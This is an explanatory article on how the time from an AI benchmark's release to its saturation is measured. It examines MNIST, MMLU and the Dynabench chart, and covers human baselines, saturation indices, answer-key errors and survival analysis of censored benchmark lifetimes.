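# The shrinking time from benchmark release to saturation in AI

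## Benchmarks, saturation and the claim that it comes sooner

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use to compare and rank systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software faults to repair. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the word to land surveying. A bench mark was a groove in a surface that held a support for the levelling rod, so that surveyors could measure heights from a common reference point.

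A benchmark can rank the best AI systems only while their scores differ. When they all score close to the maximum, researchers call the benchmark saturated and usually look for a harder one. Many researchers believe that benchmarks now saturate within months or a year or two of publication, while earlier ones lasted a decade or more.

### A simple case: handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and the task is to name the digit in each one. The name stands for "modified NIST", after the American standards agency that gathered the original samples. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) describes a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. A system learns from the training images, which come with the right answers, and is then scored on the test images,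 which it should not have seen before. A system could get every training image right by storing them all, so only unfamiliar images show whether it has learned to read digits.

MNIST has training and test images but no third set for tuning, and Keysers notes that researchers tended to run several versions of a method on the test images until they seemed to have found the best one. Error rates obtained this way are somewhat too low.

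MNIST is scored by error rate, the share of test images a system gets wrong. In Keysers's table of published results, the simplest method, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, has an error rate of 3.5%. The best single systems reached 0.42%, including a neural network that Microsoft researchers trained on artificially distorted copies of the digits. The human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test, is about 0.2%, although Keysers points out that this is an estimate and that nobody had determined it for the whole test set.

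Headroom is the gap between the best score at a benchmark's release and either the human baseline or the highest achievable score. In their paper describing the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, AT&T researchers reported a best error rate of 0.7%. The estimated human error rate was 0.2%, which left half a percentage point of headroom, or about 50 of the 10,000 test images.

The highest score any system could get on a benchmark, its ceiling, is often below 100%. Some handwritten 4s look exactly like 9s, and some 3s like 5s, so nobody could tell from the image alone which digit the writer meant. Keysers gives an example of a test image labelled 9 for which one might prefer the answer 4, even though the scoring rule would count it as an error. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, came close to this limit. They averaged the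 predictions of 35 neural networks and got 23 of the 10,000 test images wrong, an error rate of 0.23%, which they describe as the first machine result near the human level. Many of the 23 images had broken or strange strokes, or wrong labels that a system could match only by reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling of newer benchmarks too, though it is hard to say by how much. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites a review of nine popular benchmarks that found rates of invalid questions from 2%, on the mathematics part of a general knowledge exam called MMLU, to 42% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 42% figure probably overstates the problem. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of bad items among the 50 that a screening method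 ranks as most suspect, not among all the questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also lists OpenAI's GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, which would be hard to explain if two in five of the benchmark's answers were wrong, unless the model had learned the wrong answers.

### What a saturated score can mean

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart. Two things have to hold. The best models' scores must be so close that chance could account for the differences, and those scores must be near the ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues speak of stagnation, since a new kind of model may yet break away from the pack. They also keep saturation apart from human-level performance, because two models can both beat people and still differ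 measurably from each other. (The choice of event that ends a benchmark's useful life turns out to affect the length of the interval a good deal.)

Akhtar and colleagues concede that saturation is hard to distinguish from stagnation in practice, because nobody usually knows where the ceiling is. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) count any compression of scores among the top systems as saturation, even below the nominal ceiling. They also treat saturation as dependent on which models are compared and under what conditions.

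Top models can also score close together because they are similarly good. Arena is a public website where people vote between the answers of two models, and the votes determine a rating like those used in chess. The rating has no maximum, so models cannot reach a ceiling. Yet Stanford HAI found the four leading companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 points a year earlier. Under the usual chess formula, a lead of that size means that voters prefer the first company's model to the fourth's about 53% of the time. Some of the similarity in benchmark scores may therefore reflect similar ability.

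A benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the task. That is a fair description of handwritten digit recognition after 2012, when the remaining errors came largely from bad handwriting and bad labels. Akhtar and colleagues regard this kind of saturation as desirable. A benchmark can also saturate because its questions are too easy or too few to show differences between models that people would still care about.

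Keysers's comparison of four digit readers is a small example of how similar scores can hide differences between systems. Three had error rates of 0.63%, 0.56% and 0.54%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The fourth, the Microsoft network, had an error rate of 0.42%. Each system misread between 42 and 63 images, but all four misread only eight of the same images. A simple majority vote among them would have reduced the error rate to 0.35%.

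The loss of scale follows from the shape of the relation between ability and score. Epoch AI places models on a common scale by assuming that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the steepness with which scores rise as capability grows. The logistic function, *σ*, climbs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. A small gain in capability therefore raises the score about five times as much at 50% as at 95%, and about 25 times as much as at 99%. Random error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly, so with the same number of questions, a test's ability to separate two similar models falls to a little under half its maximum at 95% and to about a fifth at 99%.

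In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, scored 92% and 91% on GSM8K, which was too easy to distinguish them. OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was nearly as useless for comparing them because it was too hard: they scored 1% and 7%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the test went from far too hard to almost too easy in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

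Tests that don't report a percentage score can also saturate. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width of that interval to a nearly saturated task suite. She adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take to do them. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it cannot in order to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Saturation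 can therefore hide an acceleration in progress. Opus 4.6 lay above the earlier trend line, but Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become noisy.

### The claim as it now stands

Stanford HAI makes the strongest version of the claim, writing in its 2026 report that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Alongside this, it cites a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. That is fast progress, but a 30-point gain does not by itself put scores near the test's ceiling. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI says more mildly that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years. This is closer to Epoch AI's statement that benchmarks "tend to saturate within 1-3 years", which Epoch AI calls a core problem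 in assessing AI trends.

Both passages describe the present, and neither lists benchmarks with dates. Showing that the interval has shortened also requires past intervals measured in the same way. Akhtar and colleagues come closest to a systematic count of the present, rating 29 of 60 text-based benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those older than five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. So many young benchmarks would probably not be saturated if saturation still took a decade. However, much of the sample came from tests that large developers repeatedly use in their own reports, which are likely to attract the most effort. The saturation index can also be high when models cluster at a low score. The ratings depend on the index's settings as well. When Akhtar and colleagues changed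 the weight given to test-set size, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although their order changed little.

The way a chart presents scores can make a benchmark look closer to saturation than it is. Stanford HAI plots each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than people. It reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The second number is apparently a share of the human baseline, because the same chapter gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a raw score of about 76%. If so, roughly a quarter of the tasks were still unsolved, and the benchmark still had considerable room to distinguish between models.

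### Who needs benchmarks to stay informative

Developers are the most frequent users of benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as a fairly cheap way to get regular signals about a model during training, and as a standard part of release announcements. Companies will pay for a good result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Researchers outside the companies cannot use a benchmark that no longer separates models to tell whether a new method is an improvement.

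Buyers face a similar difficulty. Stanford HAI found that models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage, corporate finance and legal work, with as little as 3 percentage points separating the top 15. A law firm could not choose a supplier from scores that close, and Stanford HAI expects cost, speed and reliability to matter more as the leading models become harder to tell apart.

Eriksson and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as giving benchmarks a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15. Under Article 51 and Annex XIII, benchmarks also help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a category that brings extra duties for the developer. If the chosen tests are saturated, a regulator can see that a new model passes them but not how far its abilities exceed them. Evaluators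 who look for dangerous capabilities already describe this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe abilities that could speed up AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

All of these users would have to plan differently if they could expect a new benchmark to last months instead of years. Before they do, they need to know whether the time to saturation is really shrinking and, if so, why.

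## How the time from release to saturation is measured

A release-to-saturation interval is the time from a benchmark's publication to a stated endpoint, such as the day a model first beat the human baseline. Calculating it requires choosing a start date and an endpoint, determining the highest achievable score, and deciding how to treat benchmarks that have not reached the endpoint. Any of these choices can change the result by years.

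### When to start counting

The simplest start date is the day a benchmark became public, and Akhtar and colleagues use the date of its paper or of its release on a site such as GitHub. The date is harder to choose for a subset of another benchmark. MATH-500 consists of 500 questions from MATH, an older mathematics benchmark, and *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) notes that developers moved from the full set to the smaller one in their reports. Akhtar and colleagues date MATH-500 to March 2021, when the full set came out, and give it a starting score of 6.9%, from GPT-2. Researchers selected the 500 questions later, when models were better, so counting from then would give a shorter interval and a higher starting score.

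A bigger distortion comes from counting from the first attempt at a task instead of the release of the test. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by category. From 2010, a yearly contest scored programs on whether the correct label was among their five guesses. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, gives the first phase of progress as over 14 years, from 1998, the year of an early neural network for images called LeNet, to 2012, when a program first did better than an untrained person. But ImageNet came out in 2009, so this phase took three years counted from the release, or two counted from the first contest.

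AI Impacts asked how long AI took to cross the human range in image classification generally, and 14 years is a reasonable answer to that question. AI Impacts gives the start as "before 1998" because it does not know when the first successful systems appeared. The figure misleads only when compared with times for newer benchmarks that are counted from release, because ImageNet then seems to have lasted almost five times as long as it did.

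### Four endpoints on one benchmark

The interval can end when a model crosses the human baseline, a model passes a fixed score, the top systems' scores become too close to tell the systems apart, or an organisation formally retires the benchmark. These events can happen at very different times, as MMLU shows.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020 with the paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The test has 14,079 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best systems in the paper were UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-answering data sets, which scored 48.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

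MMLU came with two human baselines. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. Both models tested at release scored higher, so by this baseline the time from release to saturation is zero. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find it (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made an "educated guess" for the rest.

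The date on which a model passed the experts depends on how the model was allowed to answer. In *Gemini* (December 2023), Google's technical report, Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% on MMLU when it gave one answer per question. It scored 90.0% when it wrote 32 worked solutions and took the majority answer, or its single answer if too few solutions agreed. Only the second score beats the expert baseline, by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 30 questions. On this count, the interval was 39 months. *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2024) repeats Google's claim that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert level on MMLU, and adds that the public could use only the smaller Pro version at the time, so outside researchers could not rerun the test that ended the interval.

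Human baselines for other benchmarks are just as fragile. AI Impacts got its "untrained human" figure for ImageNet from five people, whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%. Its "trained human" figure, an error rate of 5.1%, comes from the better of two practised annotators, who labelled 1,500 images. The neural network that beat this figure in 2015 had an error rate of 4.49%, about one standard error below the human estimate.

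A fixed score avoids the problem of finding suitable people, but someone has to choose the score. Deveci and Ataman call a benchmark saturated once a model reaches 80%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which studies how scores on different benchmarks move together, requires more than 90%. GPT-4 passed 80% on MMLU in March 2023, 30 months after the benchmark's release, with a score of 86.4%. Gemini Ultra narrowly passed 90% after 39 months, with 90.04%, using a method that generates 32 solutions per question. If that method does not count, the date is later. Among the OpenAI models that Lee lists, the first above 90% was GPT-4.1, which scored 90.2% in April 2025, after 55 months. Another developer's model may have passed 90% earlier, since Lee puts all frontier models from 2024 onwards between 88% and 93%. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% therefore adds nine months to the interval,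 or up to about two years if Gemini Ultra's score is excluded.

The third endpoint, loss of separation, depends on the scores of other top models as well as the leader's. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the middle of 2024 models had hardly improved on GPT-4's March 2023 score on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and Llama 3 all scored between 86% and 87%, and the new GPT-4o scored 87.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer choices, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points, compared with 1 point on MMLU, though part of the larger gap may come from the harder test's greater emphasis on reasoning. MMLU had stopped separating the top models by about May 2024, 44 months after release.

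Saturation is hard to date exactly because a benchmark gradually loses its ability to separate models. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, so questions stop being useful one after another as models improve. Wang and colleagues' filtering of MMLU gives a rough measure of how far this had gone. They ran eight fairly small open models on the benchmark and discarded every question that more than four answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions, or around two in five.

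A benchmark's formal retirement has a date, but that date depends on who retires it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. On 26 June 2024, *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again* (Fourrier, 2024) introduced a second version with new tests. Hugging Face's reasons for preferring MMLU-Pro to MMLU included MMLU's unanswerable questions, falling difficulty and contamination, meaning that test questions had found their way into models' training data. Model developers kept reporting MMLU scores for longer. Lee, writing in April 2026, says they stopped during the previous year.

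| Endpoint for MMLU | Event | Date | Months since September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline, crowd workers (34.5%) | Both leading models already above it | September 2020 | 0 |
| Fixed score, 80% | GPT-4 scores 86.4% | March 2023 | 30 |
| Human baseline, experts (89.8%) | Gemini Ultra scores 90.04% using 32 solutions | December 2023 | 39 |
| Fixed score, above 90% | Gemini Ultra, with the same score | December 2023 | 39 |
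| Loss of separation | Five leading models between 86% and 87.4% | about May 2024 | 44 |
| Formal retirement | Hugging Face changes its leaderboard | June 2024 | 45 |
| Fixed score, above 90%, leaving out Gemini Ultra | GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% | April 2025 | 55 at most |

A comparison between old and new benchmarks is fair only if it uses the same endpoint for both. If it used formal retirement for older benchmarks and the 80% line for newer ones, the measured interval for a benchmark with MMLU's history would be a third shorter in the newer group than in the older one.

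Reported scores are also inexact. Wang and colleagues give GPT-4o 87.4% on MMLU, while Lee gives it 88.7%, a difference about as large as the spread among the leading models in mid-2024. Wang and colleagues found that changing only the prompt style moved MMLU scores by 4 to 5 points. In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that tested every model with the same simple prompts, because differences in how people ran the test had made published scores hard to compare.

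### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Charts that follow many benchmarks at once often use the human baseline to rescale the scores:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{human}}{|\text{starting score} - \text{human}|}$$

If models start below people, every benchmark begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human baseline. For MMLU, the denominator is 40.9 points, the gap between UnifiedQA's starting score and the expert baseline. Google DeepMind's Gopher, which scored 60% in December 2021 according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), is at −0.73. GPT-4 is at −0.08, and GPT-4.1 is at +0.01.

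The rescaling makes it easy to see when each line crosses zero, but it hides how much the original scores changed. On MNIST, the best error rate fell from 0.7% to 0.23%, against an estimated 0.2% for people. After rescaling, that is a rise from −1 to −0.06, almost the same as MMLU's rise from −1 to −0.08 with GPT-4. Yet the MNIST improvement was only about half a percentage point, while the MMLU improvement was more than 37 points.

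The result also depends on whose scores serve as the human baseline. With crowd workers as the baseline, MMLU begins at +1 and GPT-4 is at +3.6, so the line never crosses zero. Rescaled scores above zero are especially hard to interpret, because their size depends on how badly the first systems did. If a benchmark's first results come only from weak models, the denominator is large and every later gain looks small.

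### A measure of lost separation

Akhtar and colleagues measure loss of separation with a saturation index between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce.

Suppose a model answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly. Another set of equally hard questions would have given a slightly different score, and the usual estimate of this variation, the standard error, is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, the square root of *n*. The standard error of the gap between the first model's score *s*₁ and the fifth model's score *s*₅ is then

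$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

The gap divided by this standard error gives *R*, and the index follows from *R*:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When all five models have the same score, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error and to 0.02 when it equals two. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when its index is at least 0.7, which means a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

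On a 400-question test where the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%, the effective size is 20, the standard error of the gap is 8.6 points, and *R* is 0.47. The index is 0.80, so the benchmark counts as saturated. If the calculation uses all 400 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points, *R* is 2.1, and the index is about 0.01, so the benchmark is clearly not saturated. The gap is then also significant at the 95% level in an ordinary test, because it is more than 1.96 standard errors.

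The discount grows with the size of the test. Replacing *n* with its square root multiplies the standard error by about 4.5 for 400 questions and by 10 for 10,000. A 10,000-question benchmark can therefore count as saturated when its first- and fifth-ranked models are almost six ordinary standard errors apart. For the MMLU scores of mid-2024 (87.4% for the first model and 86% for the fifth), the index is 0.90 with the discount and practically zero without it.

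Akhtar and colleagues chose the discount because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise always look unsaturated. A better argument for it is that the ordinary standard error, about 0.3 points for MMLU, covers only the chance involved in which questions are on the test. With the discount it is about 3 points, much closer to the 4 to 5 points by which prompts alone can move a score. Using the full *n* would also make the 0.7 cut-off very strict. If five models were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would typically put the first and fifth about 1.6 standard errors apart, for an index of about 0.07, so the index would usually fall below the cut-off even though the models were tied.

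The discount is a reasonable compromise, but the square root is one of many possible choices. Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with other settings and compared the results for their 60 benchmarks. An exponent of 0 ignores the size of the test, and an exponent of 1 uses every question.

| Change from the standard setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks in the same of five bands |
|---|---|---|
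| Gap to the third model instead of the fifth | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Exponent 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Exponent 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so the index is useful for comparing how saturated two tests are. The number of saturated benchmarks and the date each became saturated depend heavily on the exponent. In the 400-question example, the index is 0.99 with an exponent of 0, 0.80 with 0.5 and 0.01 with 1.

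The index also leaves out half of the definition, the requirement that scores be near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the index depends only on the spread of scores. Five models tied at 20% would get an index of 1. On LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, the top models scored around 79%, about one point apart, and the index was 0.99. The index for MATH-500 was only 0.92, although its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues describe the LiveBench result as stagnation, but the index alone cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation.

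To find when a benchmark became saturated, a researcher would have to recalculate the index for each past month, but Akhtar and colleagues had only snapshots of leaderboards. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tracks over time the standard deviation of scores among models released within a set period of each other, and treats a benchmark as saturated when it approaches zero. This measure can mislead because it includes small, cheap models. If a developer releases one alongside its flagship, the standard deviation rises even though the flagships remain tied.

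### How wrong answers lower the ceiling

A saturation threshold of 90% is ten points below the highest achievable score only if the answer key has no errors. If a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − *e*. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors and concludes that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

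Estimates of MMLU's error rate differ. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) labelled part of the test by hand, checking questions against their original sources where possible, and found a non-negligible share of errors that were hard to fix automatically. While building MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed the easy questions from MMLU and had experts check the rest. The experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 bad questions, together about 5% of MMLU's test set. The true share could be higher, because the experts didn't check the 5,886 easy questions, or lower, because some questions counted as bad were sound but unsuited to multiple choice.

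A system can also score above the ceiling given by the formula. Some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and a good system will sometimes pick the one in the answer key. If it did so on one faulty question in four, a 6.5% error rate would lower its maximum score by a little under 5 points, to about 95%. A model that has seen the test during training can score higher still by learning the key's wrong answers.

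If the ceiling is 93.5%, a score of 90% is 96% of the best possible, and MMLU would still not count as saturated under a fixed threshold of 95%. The expert baseline changes as well. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on results from real exams, which do not include the errors introduced when students copied practice questions from websites. If experts who score 89.8% on a clean test took MMLU with 6.5% of its answer key wrong, they would score about 84%, or slightly more if some of their mistakes matched wrong answers in the key. GPT-4 would then have beaten them in March 2023, nine months before Gemini Ultra. This estimate assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the questions and that the real exams had none.

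Wang and colleagues attributed the 2024 plateau to wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key, which lower the highest score a model can reach, and argued that the best models had already reached that limit. This is doubtful because GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% the following year, so the models of mid-2024 were probably still several points below the limit.

Some tests have a ceiling below 100% even when the answer key has no mistakes. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. Formal proofs can reach 100% because the problem statement settles what counts as correct, but creative writing cannot because its quality partly depends on the reader's taste. Using the saturation index, Majumdar found that all but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, mostly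 with top scores well below the maximum, while the saturated mathematics benchmarks had top scores near 100%. This fits the theory, but models could also score similarly on writing tests because they share a weakness that later models will overcome.

### Benchmarks that have not saturated yet

At any given time, some benchmarks are still unsaturated, and their time to saturation is known only to be longer than their current age. Statisticians call this censoring. Averaging only the saturated benchmarks makes the time to saturation appear to shrink even when it hasn't.

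Suppose every benchmark takes between one and six years to saturate, with lifetimes spread evenly over that range, so the true average is 3.5 years. Researchers publish a new group of benchmarks at the end of each year. At the end of 2026, someone averages the lifetimes of those that have saturated.

| Released at the end of | Age at the end of 2026 | Share already saturated | Average lifetime of the saturated ones |
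|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 years | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2021 | 5 years | 80% | 3.0 years |
| 2022 | 4 years | 60% | 2.5 years |
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% | 2.0 years |
| 2024 | 2 years | 20% | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 1 year | 0% | none |

The average falls by half a year with each new group, although every benchmark's time to saturation was drawn from the same distribution. Of the benchmarks released in 2024, only the short-lived ones have had time to saturate. Including the unsaturated ones at their current age doesn't help much, because the 2024 average would then be 1.9 years.

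A survival curve solves this problem. Medical researchers use such curves when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The standard version, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, works through the ages in order. At each age it asks what fraction of the benchmarks still unsaturated and under observation became saturated, and it multiplies together the fractions that survived:

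$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of benchmarks at risk at age *t*ᵢ, and *d* is the number that saturate then. A benchmark counts towards *n* for as long as it has been observed and then drops out, without being treated as saturated. With 100 benchmarks in each of the six groups above, and a year as the step, the calculation looks like this:

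| Year of life | Benchmarks at risk | Saturated in that year | Share still unsaturated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Second | 500 | 100 | 80% |
| Third | 320 | 80 | 60% |
| Fourth | 180 | 60 | 40% |
| Fifth | 80 | 40 | 20% |
| Sixth | 20 | 20 | 0% |

Half of the benchmarks have saturated by the age of three and a half, which is correct. To look for a trend, a researcher draws a separate curve for each cohort (the benchmarks released in the same period) and compares the curves at the same age. In this example, 80% of both the 2020 and 2024 cohorts were unsaturated at the age of two. If benchmarks released in 2024 lasted only one to three years, half of them would have saturated by that age, and the 2024 curve would be lower. The simple average would miss the change, because benchmarks that saturated by the age of two would have an average lifetime of 1.5 years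 whether or not lifetimes had shortened.

Real counts have the same problem. Deveci and Ataman collected scores up to August 2025 for 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier. Old tests would be mostly solved and new ones mostly unsolved even if lifetimes had never changed, and the 2025 benchmarks were at most eight months old, though Deveci and Ataman take the pattern as a sign of rapid saturation. One of the two older unsolved benchmarks, a 2015 video test called ActivityNet, was still below 80% after ten years. An average of solved benchmarks leaves it out, but in a survival curve it counts as lasting at least ten years.

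A survival curve is reliable only if benchmarks stop being reported for reasons unrelated to how close they are to saturation. This is often untrue in AI. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, the company tends to report it less or not at all for later models. If a benchmark stops being reported just before it saturates, it is counted as if it would last as long as those still being reported, so the curve overestimates the time to saturation.

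The date a benchmark reached its endpoint may be uncertain because results are infrequent. If the only MMLU scores on record were Gopher's 60% in December 2021 and GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023, a model could have passed 80% at any time in those 15 months. That uncertainty matters little for a benchmark that took a decade to saturate, but it can exceed the whole interval for one that took a year. Many benchmarks have too few results even for a rough date. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, of which only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more different times.

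## Compiled records of benchmark lifetimes

The best-known evidence that benchmarks now saturate sooner is a 2021 chart, which other publications have since extended and relabelled. It shows the time from release to saturation for a handful of benchmarks. Other researchers have studied larger samples, in one case several thousand benchmarks, but they mostly recorded which benchmarks had levelled off by a certain date rather than how long each took.

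### The Dynabench chart and its successors

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the chart in *Dynabench* to show why fixed tests were no longer enough and to support their own website, also called Dynabench, where people write test questions that fool current models. Each line follows the scores on one popular benchmark, rescaled so that the first result is −1 and the human baseline is 0. The oldest benchmarks are MNIST and Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations that a system has to transcribe. The newest is GLUE, a group of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Kiela and colleagues wrote that models once took "decades" to overtake people on a benchmark and now routinely did so "within just a few years".

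Two years later, Kiela and three co-authors called the chart "hopelessly outdated" on the blog of the company Contextual AI. They added newer language benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a short scene continues. For each benchmark, they used the best score in the paper that introduced it as the starting point and found later scores on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results.

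Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) presents the same data to a general audience. The scale is the same except that the first system scores −100 instead of −1. The data file behind the chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), covers twelve benchmarks and, as of its August 2026 update, still ends in 2023.

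These charts plot curves, so readers have to work out the intervals. Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans*, a graphic based on Contextual AI's data, gives the year models passed the human baseline on several of the benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's release year gives the intervals below. The SuperGLUE entry comes from Kiela and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that models already ranked above humans on it.

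| Benchmark | Task | Released | Human baseline passed | Interval in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | 2018 | 20 |
| Switchboard | Transcribing telephone speech | First score in the data 1998 or later | 2017 | 19 at most |
| ImageNet | Labelling photographs | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | 2018 | 2 |
| GLUE | Mixed language tasks | 2018 | 2020 | 2 |
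| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks | 2019 | By 2021 | 2 at most |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 2019 | 2023 | 4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 2021 | Not by 2023 | 2 or more |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 2021 | Not by 2023 | 2 or more |

On this record, benchmark lifetimes fell steeply from MNIST (1998) to SQuAD (2016) and have not fallen since. Most of the drop came between MNIST and ImageNet (2009). HellaSwag lasted twice as long as SQuAD, and MMLU, also among the twelve, lasted 39 months if Gemini Ultra's score counts as passing the expert baseline.

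Contextual AI noticed that the newer curves were slightly less steep and gave two reasons. Researchers had responded to the quick saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE by building much harder tests, and they had changed how they tested models. Systems tested on GLUE had usually trained on thousands of labelled examples from the benchmark, whereas after GPT-3 researchers often gave a model only a few worked examples in the prompt, or none. Having fewer examples makes a test harder for the same model, so this change may explain part of HellaSwag's longer interval.

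GSM8K's lifetime also depends on the endpoint chosen. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, so the benchmark passed a 90% threshold within about two years of release, but Voronoi still lists humans as ahead of AI on it.

### How much the old benchmarks can prove

Only three of the twelve benchmarks came out before 2016, so the chart's evidence of slower saturation in earlier years comes from those three alone. All three test image or speech recognition, while the nine later ones test language, mathematics or programming. The chart therefore cannot separate the effect of a benchmark's date from the effect of its subject. Image benchmarks from 2018, for example, might have lasted longer than GLUE did.

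Kiela and colleagues also chose popular benchmarks, which favours older benchmarks that took a long time to saturate. Suppose researchers in the 1990s published ten benchmarks, of which nine saturated in three years and one lasted 20. The average lifetime would be 4.7 years, but by 2021 most people would remember only the one that lasted 20 years. Short-lived benchmarks from 2018 were still familiar in 2021, so the chart includes them. A comparison of this kind would show lifetimes shrinking even if they had stayed the same. The size of this bias is unknown because nobody has compiled the forgotten benchmarks of the 1990s in the same way.

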